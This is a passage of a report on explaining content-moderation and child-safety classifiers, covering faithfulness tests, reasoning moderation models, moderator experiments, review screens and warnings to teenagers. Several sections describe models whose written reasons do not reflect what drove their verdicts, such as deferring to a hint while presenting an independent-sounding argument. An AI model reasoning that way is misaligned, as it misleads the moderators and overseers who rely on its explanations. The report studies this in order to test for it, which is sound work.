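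Long highlights also tend to do well on these measures, because deleting more words usually changes the score more. *ERASER* therefore fixes the length of the highlights at the average number of words that people highlight. It also reports results for words chosen at random. This comparison is needed because a comprehensiveness of 0.32 would mean little if deleting random words lowered the score by 0.30. *ERASER* calls the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

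### Tests on models that detect harmful text

There is much more evidence on hate speech than on grooming or self-harm. The classic dataset for comparison is *HateXplain* (2020), which contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab. Crowd workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified each hateful or offensive label.

The researchers trained some models on the labels alone and others on both the labels and the words that people had highlighted. They used attention or LIME to pick out the five most important words in each post, and measured agreement with an F1 score that compares those words with the highlighted ones. The models are old, but the results show how far plausibility and faithfulness can diverge.

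| Model | Method | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network trained on highlights | Attention | 51% | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Recurrent network trained on highlights | LIME | 41% | 0.34 | −0.08 |
| BERT | Attention | 50% | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| BERT | LIME | 47% | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| BERT trained on highlights | Attention | 41% | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| BERT trained on highlights | LIME | 45% | 0.50 | 0.00 |

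For the recurrent network, attention matched people's word choices much better than LIME did, but deleting the words LIME chose lowered the score more. The researchers had trained this network's attention to imitate the human highlights, so it could pick words that looked right to people but had little effect on the score. A company that asked moderators which highlights they preferred might well choose the less faithful method.

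For BERT, training on the highlights made the words LIME selected more faithful but slightly less plausible. Comparing models is less reliable than comparing methods on one model, because if a model gives more extreme scores, those scores can fall further when words are removed.

The human labels are not fully reliable either. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that a newer model disagreed with the dataset's labels on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed those disagreements and found problems in 335 of them. An explanation can therefore get a low plausibility score because the crowd workers were wrong.

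*X-MuTeST* (2026), a multilingual hate speech benchmark, still uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Its final explanations combine words chosen by analysing the classifier with words chosen by a separate language model. The language model's words may help a reader understand the post, but they are not evidence of what the classifier relied on.

Dhara and Sheth studied what explanations can reveal about errors. They trained RoBERTa on 20,000 comments from news sites and tested it on another 4,000. Its accuracy was 94%, but only 316 of the test comments were toxic, so a model that never flagged anything would have reached 92%. The classifier flagged 314 comments, 118 of them wrongly, and missed 120 toxic ones.

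SHAP usually attributed correct flags mostly to a few obvious insults. It often attributed incorrect flags to a single negative or political word, as in a sarcastic comment about Hillary Clinton. For the toxic comments the classifier missed, the evidence was weak and scattered because the hostility was indirect.

Engineers could use these patterns to improve a child-safety classifier. For example, if explanations of false alarms about self-harm often highlighted the word "die", they could add more harmless messages containing it to the training data. But a moderator cannot distrust every flag that rests on one or two words, because many correct flags do too. Dhara and Sheth also relied on selected examples and did not measure faithfulness, so some of the differences may come from the explanation methods rather than the classifier.

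Even a faithful explanation can give a false impression of the world. Prama and colleagues used SHAP and LIME to explain their model of bullying severity, and concluded that people with a history of being bullied are at greater risk. But the formula that produced their labels already gave past bullying the largest weight of any vulnerability factor (0.42), and the model took the same factors as inputs. The explanations may therefore describe the model accurately but do little more than recover that formula.

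### Language models that read a policy and give reasons

A list of word weights is hard for most people to use. Some newer classifiers are language models that write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences before giving a verdict. One of these is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025 in two sizes that anyone can download.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that takes a platform's policy along with the item to classify, then writes its reasoning and a conclusion. An ordinary classifier never receives the policy and has to infer it from thousands of labelled examples. If the policy told gpt-oss-safeguard to ignore exaggeration about losing a game, the model might write that the teenager's message directly follows a lost match and that the exception applies. A platform can change the policy by editing the text, without retraining the model.

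OpenAI first built an internal version, Safety Reasoner, and trained it by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. This trains the model to reach the right verdict, but it does not test whether the written reasoning accurately describes how the model reached it.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports the accuracy figures. In the hardest test, a model had to apply several policies to each item, and its answer counted as correct only if it got every policy right.

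| Model | All policies right | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation data | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |

The scores in the first column understate how accurate the models are on individual decisions. With five independent policies, for example, a model that was right on 86% of individual decisions would get all five right only 47% of the time. Still, OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A company with that many labelled grooming conversations might therefore have to give up some accuracy to get written reasons.

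Safety reasoning also takes a lot of computing power, as much as 16% of the total in some of OpenAI's launches. For self-harm, the company therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the content they select to Safety Reasoner. Safety Reasoner's written reasons cannot explain why a fast classifier selected a message, and there are no written reasons for messages the classifier misses. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models handle only text, so they cannot examine a suspected abuse image.

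A rule written into a classifier's policy may have little effect on its decisions. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested this on ShieldGemma, a Google model that scores text against a written policy. The researchers added a sentence stating that reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves, are not a violation. The average score for reclaimed slurs fell by only 0.13, enough to change the verdict only for posts that had scored between 0.50 and 0.63. Scores for derogatory uses also fell, by 0.06. A platform that writes an exception for gaming jokes should compare scores with and without it before telling anyone that its classifier makes allowances for them. *Case as Judge* notes that minor changes of wording can also alter decisions on identical content.

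### Whether the stated reasons drove the answer

OpenAI warns that the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard can contain invented content, including statements that do not reflect the policy the model received. The company did not train the reasoning to look good, which at least avoids teaching the model to write polished reasoning that hides its mistakes. On the model's download page, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, OpenAI cautions against showing the raw reasoning to general users.

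The best evidence on the underlying model comes from *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Young gave 12 open models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. The hint might be a statement that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, or that the model had chosen it before. When a model switched to the suggested answer, Young checked its reasoning for any acknowledgement of the hint's influence.

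GPT-OSS-120B, on which the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model is based, acknowledged the hints in 84.9% of these cases. The other models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. In an earlier test with less explicit hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, so the test's design greatly affects the result.

The choice of judge also affects the measured faithfulness rate. A companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), judged the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall faithfulness rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. A vendor that advertises "85% faithful reasoning" should therefore explain what it tested and who or what judged it.

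When Young hinted to GPT-OSS-120B that it had already chosen an answer, the model acknowledged the hint in only 16.7% of cases. This figure is uncertain because the hint changed few answers. But a moderation system could easily do something similar by telling the reasoning model that a fast classifier had already flagged the message. The model might defer to that flag and then write an independent-sounding argument for it.

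Young also searched for keywords that referred to the hints. GPT-OSS-120B used them in 93.0% of its reasoning but in none of its final answers. A platform that keeps only the final answer may therefore lose the text that mentions the real influence. However, these were exam questions, and nobody has shown that the same rates apply to messages from teenagers.

In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained the same language model to moderate content using the same examples with and without written reasoning. The average F1 score was 81.4% either way. Generating the reasoning again changed the verdict on only about 5% of inputs. Na also found that the model's internal state indicated the final verdict near the start of its writing. Na argues from this that the reasoning often justifies a decision the model has already reached.

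The 5% figure is weaker evidence than it may seem. Someone who adds up a column of numbers twice should get the same total both times, but that would not mean the adding played no part in reaching it. Evidence from the internal state is more persuasive, and the equal F1 scores show that these models did not need reasoning to do well on standard tests. Na studied models trained differently from gpt-oss-safeguard, so the results may not apply to it.

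In the same study, a small classifier without reasoning caught 44.8% of harmful items and a reasoning model caught 10.1%, with thresholds set so that 1% of harmless items were wrongly flagged. A platform that scans millions of messages needs a false positive rate of 1% or lower. The small classifier also needed about a hundredth of the computing power. Na suggests using it for every item and producing a written rationale only when somebody asks for one. This rationale would be post hoc and would need testing like any other.

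*ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes moderation models that identify a danger in their reasoning but label the item safe, or find nothing wrong but label it unsafe. The researchers check whether the reasoning applies the policy correctly and whether the verdict follows from that reasoning. A team could use both checks on a self-harm classifier, because a person needs to review a message immediately if the classifier's reasoning mentions a suicide plan but its verdict is "safe".

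Reasoning that passes these checks may still be unfaithful, because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a model can learn to write plausible reasons while making its decision in a partly separate way. Consistent reasoning does not guarantee accuracy either. In one of their comparisons, a standard training method produced more consistent reasoning than their own method but a lower F1 score, 80.7% against 81.6%.

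### Explanations written after the decision

A model can give its verdict and then explain it, instead of reasoning first. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) asked models for a moderation decision and then, in a further message, for two or three sentences of explanation and exact quotations from the policy. Software can easily confirm that a quotation appears in the policy, but not that the quoted rule influenced a decision the model had already made.

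*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that asking a model for an explanation can also affect how accurately it answers. A platform that reruns the model to get an explanation may therefore be explaining a slightly different decision from the one that restricted the user. The paper argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit explanations that models write about themselves, and that one run proves little because the output varies.

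Some developers have turned to highlighting phrases instead. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) cites the risk of unfaithful reasoning and presents a model, ARBITER, that also lists the phrases that made a prompt unsafe. Such a list is much easier to test than a written argument, because a team can delete the phrases from the prompt and see whether the classification changes.

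ARBITER's successor skips the written reasoning to save time and reconstructs it on request. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that the reconstructions closely resemble ARBITER's reasoning, with similarity scores between 0.83 and 0.89. This shows that the new model can imitate ARBITER's reasoning, but not that the reconstructions describe how it made its own decisions.

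The bullying detector from García-Méndez and de Arriba-Pérez uses one model to explain another. After a random forest classifies a post, GPT-4o-mini receives the post, the forest's classification and confidence, and the yes-or-no answers that GPT-4o-mini gave earlier. The researchers instruct it to explain in under 500 characters why the post was put in that category. They chose this approach because SHAP and LIME produce numbers that ordinary users find hard to understand, which is a fair criticism.

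However, GPT-4o-mini receives no information about which answers mattered to the forest. The instructions present all seven answers as features the forest used, although an earlier step discarded most of the available features, possibly including some of these answers. The instructions also omit the style measures and word counts. If the forest flagged a post mainly because of its length and the post also contained an insult, the explanation would almost certainly attribute the flag to the insult. García-Méndez and de Arriba-Pérez do not report testing whether the explanations are faithful to the forest.

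A better design would calculate the SHAP contributions first and use the language model only to put them into words. Software could then reject any explanation that mentioned a feature with no real contribution. This would stop the language model from adding new weaknesses, though SHAP's own would remain.

Fluency makes bad explanations harder to notice. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), people rated explanations that language models had written for hate speech flags. When the flag was wrong, the ratings for content fell, but the writing was still acceptably fluent. Some explanations also exaggerated how toxic a text was. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) accepts that such explanations can usefully communicate a possible reason or suggest a hypothesis, but argues that a plausible explanation does not show that the model has found the source of a decision. A moderator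 could use the explanation as a suggestion about what to look for in the message.

### Checks before anyone sees an explanation

Most of these checks require only extra runs of the model. A team should decide what counts as a pass before running them.

1. Save the exact input, policy, model version, score and threshold for every decision, and explain that saved decision, not a new run of an updated model.
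2. Delete the highlighted words from several hundred flagged messages, then delete the same number of random words instead. If the scores fall by similar amounts, the highlights are not informative.
3. Score the highlighted words alone. If the score rises, find the words that had been lowering it and show those as well.
4. Generate the explanation several times, and again after a trivial change such as an extra full stop. If the main reason keeps changing, do not show it.
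5. For written reasons, use software to confirm that every quotation from the policy or the message is genuine. Have people check a sample to see whether the rule applies and the verdict follows.
6. Add something that should not matter, such as a note that another classifier has flagged the message. Count how often the verdict changes, and how often the reasons mention the note when it does.
7. Give a model that explains another model's decisions the opposite verdict. If it defends that verdict just as confidently, its text is not evidence about the classifier.
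8. Report the results separately for correct and wrong flags, and for each harm and language. An explanation that works well for English insults may fail on Tagalog messages about self-harm.

If an explanation fails the tests, the platform can still show the flagged message, the rule and how often flags with similar scores are correct. If it passes, the platform should claim no more than the tests support. For "I just wanna die lol", a moderator could read that "die" raised the score, that "lol" lowered it, and that the score would have been 0.70 without "lol". The moderator still has to judge whether the teenager was joking.

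## What helps a moderator decide

A moderator who receives the teenager's message must confirm the flag, reject it or pass the case to a specialist. Hundreds of other cases may be waiting, many of them distressing, so the moderator often decides in seconds. EU law also requires a statement of reasons for removing the message.

An explanation could save the moderator some work by naming the rule that may apply, pointing to the relevant passage in a long conversation, or showing that the teenager had just lost a game. It could also indicate that the classifier has low confidence or performs badly on slang. Researchers have tested several of these ideas, but mostly on hate speech and mostly with people who are not moderators.

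### Highlighted words and general rules

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) reports the main experiment with professional moderators. Twenty-five Snapchat moderators each judged 2,400 English posts, 800 in each of three conditions: the post alone, the post with the general policy rule it supposedly broke, or the post with highlighted words and a label for each. In a post comparing immigrants to parasites, for example, the labels marked the target and the words that made the dehumanising comparison.

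| Shown with the post | Average change in time per post | Moderators who became faster | Moderators who became slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | +0.02 seconds (not significant) | 20% | 28% |
| Labelled highlights | −1.34 seconds | 36% | 12% |

The highlights saved moderators 7.4% of the 18.14 seconds they took per post on average, or about 22 minutes over 1,000 posts. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed their accuracy, even on posts where the explanation was wrong. In a survey afterwards, 84% preferred the highlights. Most said they looked at the general rule only when in doubt, and 12% ignored it. For the same reason, a classifier that returns only a category name, as Hive's does, probably gives an experienced moderator little help.

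The highlights were better than most platforms could have produced. People wrote them, and the researchers added errors so that 80% of the posts had a correct explanation. The best model available for the task had an F1 score of only 53%. All three moderators who became slower had started with the highlights, so they may just have been getting used to unfamiliar posts.

The result may not apply to grooming. In a conversation of 2,000 turns, a classifier that points to the right passage could save a moderator far more than a second. But a moderator who reads only that passage could easily miss something the classifier didn't flag, which is less likely with a single post.

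The moderators also told Calabrese and colleagues that when they are unsure in their regular work, the cause is usually slang, unknown words or symbols, or missing cultural context. Highlighting the word "die" does not help a moderator who does not know the phrase that follows it.

### How an explanation can persuade people of the wrong answer

In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) asked 2,400 online participants to rate how hateful 100 tweets were, from 1 to 5. Some saw only the tweet, while others also saw an explanation from GPT-3, an older language model. The researchers had told GPT-3 to explain either why the tweet was hateful or why it was not.

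For tweets that were not hateful, the average rating rose from 3.16 to 3.64 when people saw a GPT-3 explanation for why the tweets were hateful, and fell to 2.73 when they saw one for why the tweets were not. When people saw both explanations side by side, the average was 3.14, almost the same as with no explanation.

Wang and colleagues also report that explanations led people to misclassify about 20% of the tweets. This figure is less reliable because it compares the majority views of two different groups of three people. Earlier annotators had disagreed about half of the tweets, so some labels would probably have changed anyway. Reading both sides takes effort. The longer version of the two-sided text averaged 173 words, and 69 of 300 participants gave their rating without scrolling to the end.

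Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. A written explanation can strengthen this bias because judging whether an argument sounds convincing is easier than working out the answer independently. Links to evidence can reduce this over-reliance, but few people open them, according to research reviewed in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

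Some arithmetic shows why greater agreement with a model need not mean greater accuracy. Suppose a model is right about a share a of items, and an explanation makes moderators agree with it more often by an amount d, whether it is right or wrong. Their accuracy changes by

d × a − d × (1 − a) = d(2a − 1).

If half of the flags are correct, more agreement from moderators does not change their accuracy. If only 15% are correct, as with the opaque image model in the earlier invented example, a 10-point rise in agreement lowers accuracy by 7 points. At Yubo, where 87% of flags were correct, the same rise would increase accuracy by about 7 points, although the moderators would be no better at telling correct flags from wrong ones.

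### Help from newer language models

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, studied people who report illegal posts rather than moderators who review them. The 450 participants, all living in Germany, looked through a feed of 12 posts and chose which German law each of the two illegal posts broke. A third had no help. Another third saw one law suggested by an AI system, with a short reason, and the rest saw arguments for and against several laws. For those with help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

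| Kind of help | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Median time when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% | 204 seconds |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% | 236 seconds |

Taken at face value, these figures mean that a single suggestion gives better results only if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. Yubo's grooming flags would barely meet that threshold, and a queue of mostly wrong flags would fall below it. The threshold is rough, because the difference between the two groups when the AI was right could be due to chance. It may also not apply to moderators, because choosing among laws is a different task from confirming or rejecting a flag.

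The AI's errors were most damaging when it suggested a law similar to the correct one. A moderation classifier would make a comparable mistake if it confused discussing self-harm with promoting it. Many of the other laws had only minimal or placeholder arguments, so a system with persuasive text for every option might confuse people more than this one did.

A moderator may benefit more from learning what a first judgement overlooked than from seeing a model's prediction. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to find overlooked cues in conversations between people and chatbots. In their experiment, 232 people judged whether conversations were toxic after seeing the verdict of one group of earlier annotators. Their accuracy was 49.8% with that verdict alone. Adding a strong model's prediction made no real difference (48.2%), but adding the overlooked cues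 raised accuracy to 60.9%.

That result is still poor, and "right" here only meant agreeing with the majority of all annotators. But it suggests that a moderator who already knows a message was flagged may learn more from being told it was sent just after a lost match than from a second model's verdict.

### Testing people alone, with a score and with an explanation

The experiment that best separates useful help from over-reliance is a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). Online participants judged AI-written sentences, either alone or with one of nine kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence.

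Search results and quoted evidence, shown without the AI fact-checker's reasoning and verdict, were the only kind of help that significantly improved people's accuracy overall. When the fact-checker was right, unaided people were correct 71.3% of the time. Search results and evidence raised this to 79.3%, and adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised it to 86%. When the fact-checker was wrong, people who saw the reasoning and verdict did significantly worse than unaided people, while those who saw only search results and evidence scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% unaided.

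When the AI's verdict was wrong, showing it alone did not make people's decisions significantly worse in statistical terms, but showing it with a confidence score did. Showing two opposing AI arguments neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because people ignored them. The case for showing moderators both sides is therefore weaker than the results from Sekwenz and colleagues suggest.

Practice also changed the results. In a later round, unaided participants judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the difficult sentences, evidence no longer helped, and the full output with verdict and confidence made people less accurate. Professional moderators have far more practice, so they may gain less from such help than these participants did at first.

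A platform can test how a classifier's explanations affect its own moderators' decisions, using past cases with well-established answers. One group sees the item alone, a second also sees the classifier's score, and a third sees the item with both the score and an explanation. Without the second group, the team could not tell whether the score or the explanation had influenced the moderators.

| What the moderator sees | Correct when the model is right | Correct when the model is wrong | Overall, if the model is right 80% of the time | Overall, if the model is right 50% of the time |
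|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 75% |
| Item and score | 88% | 55% | 81% | 72% |
| Item, score and explanation | 95% | 35% | 83% | 65% |

Moderators who see the explanation catch half as many of the model's errors as those who see only the item. The team would still conclude that the explanation helped if it tested only the queue in which the model is right 80% of the time. If the model became less accurate, perhaps because teenagers' slang had changed, the explanation would make decisions worse.

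The test needs many items that the model got wrong. With 40 decisions on such items in each group, a 20-point difference could easily be chance, but with 400, a 10-point difference would be hard to dismiss. The team should include harmful messages that the classifier missed, because a low score could lead a moderator to reject a user's genuine report. If each moderator works in all three conditions, the order of the conditions should vary, as it did in the Snapchat experiment. The team should also repeat the test after moderators have had a few months of practice.

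Nobody should view extra images of suspected CSAM for an experiment. A platform could instead vary the information it shows reviewers with cases they already have to review, then check a sample of their decisions against later findings by a hotline or the police.

### Reviewing abuse images

People who review abuse images should see no more of them than they need to make a decision. Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, tested six screen designs with online workers and found that interactive blurring could reduce the emotional impact of disturbing pictures. But more recent experiments with mock moderators found no such benefit from blurring or greyscale. *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023) adds that blurring often hides information a moderator needs. With suspected CSAM, that could include the features that show someone's age.

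None of these studies could lawfully use CSAM, so their results may not apply to it. Blurring has little downside if reviewers can turn it off, but employers should not use it in place of shorter shifts and psychological support.

Ranking the queue can help reviewers reach urgent cases sooner. But a classifier's score, such as the review priority that Google's Content Safety API assigns, usually measures how likely an image is to be abusive, not how severe the abuse is. In 2020 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) described plans for a classifier that would also help analysts focus on reports showing the youngest children. According to ROOST, OpenAI's new classifier performs less well on images of the youngest children, so ranking by its score alone could put some of those images near the bottom of the queue. A team should therefore also rank cases by signs of urgency, such as recent contact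 between an adult and a child.

Hotline analysts have to describe an image as well as confirm that it is illegal. The IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* explains that its 17 analysts record the full range of data for images. For videos, which pose a greater risk to the analysts' welfare, they record only the severity and whether the material appears to be self-generated or AI-generated. A classifier could suggest these labels and save some viewing time. But platforms rely on hotlines' hash lists, so if an analyst accepted a classifier's error, it could spread to every service using the list. Analysts should probably grade an image before they see any suggestion.

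*Applying Artificial Intelligence for Age Estimation in Digital Forensic Investigations* (2022) notes that police must establish whether the person shown is a child, and often estimate their age. Police also have to find the people involved. An explanation of the classifier's score does little to help with that search, because a heat map cannot identify a suspect. OpenAI advises companies to include as much identifying information as possible in their reports, such as IP addresses and device IDs.

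### A model reviewer screen

Suppose a moderator opens a case about the message "I just wanna die lol". The full message appears at the top, with the conversation before and after it and a note that the sender had just lost a match. The experiment by Guo and colleagues supports pointing out context that the classifier did not use. How much of the conversation to show is a matter of judgement, because with more context the moderator also reads more of a teenager's private messages.

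The screen highlights "die" as raising the score and "lol" as lowering it. Calabrese and colleagues' results suggest that labelled highlights save time, but the platform should use them only if they pass the faithfulness tests described earlier. A short definition appears beside any slang. The Snapchat moderators' comments support showing these definitions, although that experiment did not test them.

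The moderator chooses "confirm", "reject" or "unsure" before seeing the score, and only then sees how often flags with similar scores have proved correct. Jain and colleagues found that showing verdicts with confidence scores caused over-reliance, and they cite earlier research in which asking people to decide first reduced it. This report's judgement is that the score should be expressed as a frequency, such as "about 4 in 10", and that moderators should be able to skip this step in an emergency, using a button for immediate escalation that is always visible.

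If the moderator and the classifier disagree, the screen shows the evidence for each interpretation in a few lines. Sekwenz and colleagues recommend showing arguments for both sides only in uncertain cases and disagreements, because the arguments slow people down. They should be short, since many people in the GPT-3 experiment did not read to the end.

A small panel lists the classifier's known weaknesses that apply to this case, such as poor accuracy on gaming slang. ROOST's free review tool, Coop, already has a space for each outside classifier's model card, though the vendor may have left it empty. Warnings alone offer limited protection. Jain and colleagues repeatedly told participants that the AI's output could be misleading, but many still relied on it too much. In this report's judgement, a specific warning may work better than a general one.

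To close the case, the moderator selects the rule and writes the facts that support the decision. The screen does not draft these reasons, because neither kind of AI help improved the reasons people wrote in the German experiment, and a fluent draft might lead a moderator to approve a decision without checking it. The moderator's own account would also be a more reliable basis for the statement of reasons that the platform may have to give the teenager.

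Earlier decisions about the same account appear only after the moderator has made a first choice. The delay is a judgement, based on the risk that one mistaken decision will influence the next. ROOST's *Project Roadmap* includes a plan to make recent decisions more prominent in Coop, which should make repeated grooming attempts easier to notice.

The review screen needs further protections when it shows suspected abuse images. According to ROOST, Coop blurs images and videos by default, reveals an image only while the reviewer's cursor is over it, and can display media in greyscale and mute videos. ROOST's *Child Safety (NCMEC)* describes a separate queue that only three staff roles can open, with a guided form for reporting to NCMEC. The evidence that blurring protects reviewers is mixed, but restricting access is justified even without experimental evidence.

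## What a teenager can be told

A teenager usually needs a much less detailed explanation than a moderator, and its content should depend on what the classifier flagged. A teenager who receives messages from a possible groomer needs help recognising the danger. If a platform labels a teenager's joke as bullying, the teenager needs to know which message was labelled and how to contest the label. A teenager who wrote "I just wanna die" and meant it needs someone to talk to, and a list of word weights would distract from that.

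An explanation meant to help someone contest a label must accurately describe how the classifier reached it, because arguing against a reason the classifier never used is pointless. A warning about another person can be useful without explaining the classifier's decision. "This person asked you to keep your chats secret" is a true and useful statement about the conversation, even if the platform's model is too opaque to show whether the request affected the score. In that case, the platform shouldn't say that it flagged the conversation because of the request.

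### Warnings about messages from other people

Teenagers can notice some harmful messages without a classifier. Research by CDT (2023), an American digital rights organisation, found that young people already try to assess the risk of unwanted direct messages. They mostly described unsolicited messages from strangers, often with sexual content.

Grooming is harder to recognise because it can look like friendship or romance. *From Vulnerable to Resilient* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) criticises the "stranger danger" myth, which leads people to expect an obviously suspicious adult. Unwanted sexual advances more often come from someone who seems harmless or whom the teenager already knows. A warning should therefore describe what the other person is doing. The paper uses a well-known six-stage description of grooming: making friends, building a relationship, checking whether the teenager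 is alone and will keep a secret, making the relationship seem special, introducing sex and arranging to meet. Several of these are concrete behaviours that a warning can mention before anything sexual happens.

*Towards Enforcing Good Digital Citizenship* (Obajemu, Agha and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of what teenagers want from such warnings. In it, 21 Americans aged 13 to 17 considered two invented situations: a stranger asks for the teenager's home address, and a stranger calls the teenager ugly and sends a vulgar image. For each, the teenagers compared a general warning, a filter that hid the content until they chose to see it, and a set of suggested actions such as blocking the sender. They also judged versions aimed at the sender. The table shows how many ranked each design first, averaged across the situations where necessary.

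| Situation | General warning | Filter | Suggested actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for an address | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Bullying | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| All versions for the recipient | 2 | 8 | 11 |
| All versions for the sender | 4 | 12 | 5 |

Seventeen of the 21 teenagers wanted a warning to explain why it had appeared, and 19 wanted it to offer a safe action. One 17-year-old asked of the warning without an explanation, "why should I care?" The order of presentation may have slightly hurt the general warning, because the researchers always showed it first and the others then added something to it. But the teenagers objected that it told them about a risk and left them to deal with it, and that objection does not depend on the order.

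Fifteen of the teenagers thought the filter could make content more tempting by hiding it, and 13 said they would uncover the hidden text in the address example. They were warier of images. In the bullying example, six said they would uncover the text and four said they would uncover the picture, while ten gave mixed or unclear answers.

Fifteen also wanted to choose which contacts the safety features applied to, for example by turning them off for friends. This would prevent many false alarms about jokes, but it would also turn off warnings about a groomer who had become a friend. A platform could therefore exempt trusted contacts from bullying warnings but keep the grooming warnings on.

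A warning to the recipient should leave out private information about the other person, such as earlier reports or the exact age the platform has estimated. The platform also should not present conversations without a warning as safe, because Yu and colleagues found that general moderation models often miss subtle risks to young people.

### Labels on a teenager's own messages

Obajemu and colleagues also tested notices for someone about to send a harmful message. One design underlined the risky words and suggested a replacement. Another told the sender that the recipient would see a censored version. The teenagers preferred this one because they thought it would be a stronger deterrent. Seventeen of them wanted the sender to be reprimanded in some way.

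However, they were imagining a sender who meant harm. A reprimand would be unfair to a teenager whose joke the classifier had misread, and the platform often can't tell the two apart. A notice to the sender should therefore identify the message, say which rule it may break and make it easy to disagree. It should say "This message might hurt someone" rather than "You are bullying someone", which leaves no room for a mistake. If the platform closes the account, the teenager will need a fuller notice and a way to appeal.

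Teenagers may find an explanation of what would have changed the result easier to use than a list of reasons. *Designing Visual Explanations and Learner Controls to Engage Adolescents* (2024) tested explanations for exercises that an AI system recommended to pupils. Explanations of why the system chose an exercise could help teachers but did not always meet the adolescents' needs. "What-if" explanations were better received, partly because they could motivate pupils. Such explanations do no damage when they help a pupil get a harder exercise, but a bully could use one to learn which word to remove and send the same insult again. For bullying, the notice should leave out the score, the threshold and any tested rewording that would pass.

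### A dashboard whose labels teenagers can correct

MOSafely, the dashboard that Ma and colleagues built, gives teenagers unusual control over labels. It began with a study in which 20 adolescents helped design ethical ways of collecting their data. That study led to a basic requirement that the dashboard report risks openly to teenagers and not be a surveillance device. A youth board of seven teenagers aged 15 to 17 then worked with the researchers for more than a year. Its members criticised early prototypes and suggested changes, including clearer privacy controls and designs that would take control away from the platforms.

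A teenager downloads their messages from a service such as Instagram or X and uploads them to the dashboard. Cards show how many conversations contain risks, divided by type of risk and by relationship with the other person. If a label on a message looks wrong, the teenager clicks "Report Wrong Assessment", chooses the correct type of risk and can add a comment. They can also correct the relationship. The researchers intend to use these corrections to improve the classifiers.

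Teenagers would have many labels to correct. The cyberbullying classifier was only 68% accurate on conversations, with an F1 score of 63%. The relationship classifier was 80% accurate, so about one label in five was wrong, and a teenager might find a friend listed as a stranger. Teenagers would have more reason to question the labels if the dashboard showed error rates beside them.

Ma and colleagues evaluated their dashboard by interviewing 33 adults between November 2023 and April 2024: 10 researchers, 11 people in jobs such as teaching, therapy and youth work, and 12 from industry. The adults watched a video of the dashboard with example data the team had made up. The team has not yet shown how teenagers respond to the finished dashboard, so the adults' comments about teenagers are predictions. They are well-informed ones, since the adults had worked in their fields for about 20 years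 on average.

The adults liked the clear layout and the way teenagers could change the labels. One said this avoided being judgmental. But they found the risk categories and percentages confusing, such as the unexplained "image" risk of 100%. Some still wanted more numbers. One suggested telling teenagers "relationship X 22% with strangers", which is also confusing because a reader can't tell what the 22% is a share of.

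Several also doubted that teenagers would label their own conversations accurately. A business owner worried that a teenager might relabel "bullying" as a friend's teasing and so play down real harm. A youth advocate pointed out that a teenager might dismiss coercion or extortion because they knew the person responsible. Ma and colleagues propose that the dashboard ask about unclear cases, such as whether a message is teasing or bullying, and treat the teenager's interpretation as correct.

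Accepting a teenager's correction of a "teasing" label is reasonable when the teenager received the message, because the recipient knows best whether it hurt. It is less reasonable when the teenager wrote the message. For grooming, even the recipient's view can be unreliable, since a groomer tries to convince the child that nothing is wrong. A correction could immediately change what the teenager sees on the dashboard without automatically becoming a training label. If a relabelled conversation later included a request to meet in secret, the dashboard should warn the teenager again.

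### Notices about distress

Teenagers may be more open to automated detection of self-harm than many adults expect, provided the right person responds. *Perceptions of Alerts Issued by Social Media Platforms* (Laestadius, 2021) reports 2019 interviews with 42 Latinx teenagers in Milwaukee. The interviewers asked how they would feel if an app automatically alerted an adult when they or their friends posted about self-harm. Most were in favour, often because they had noticed that people ignore such posts.

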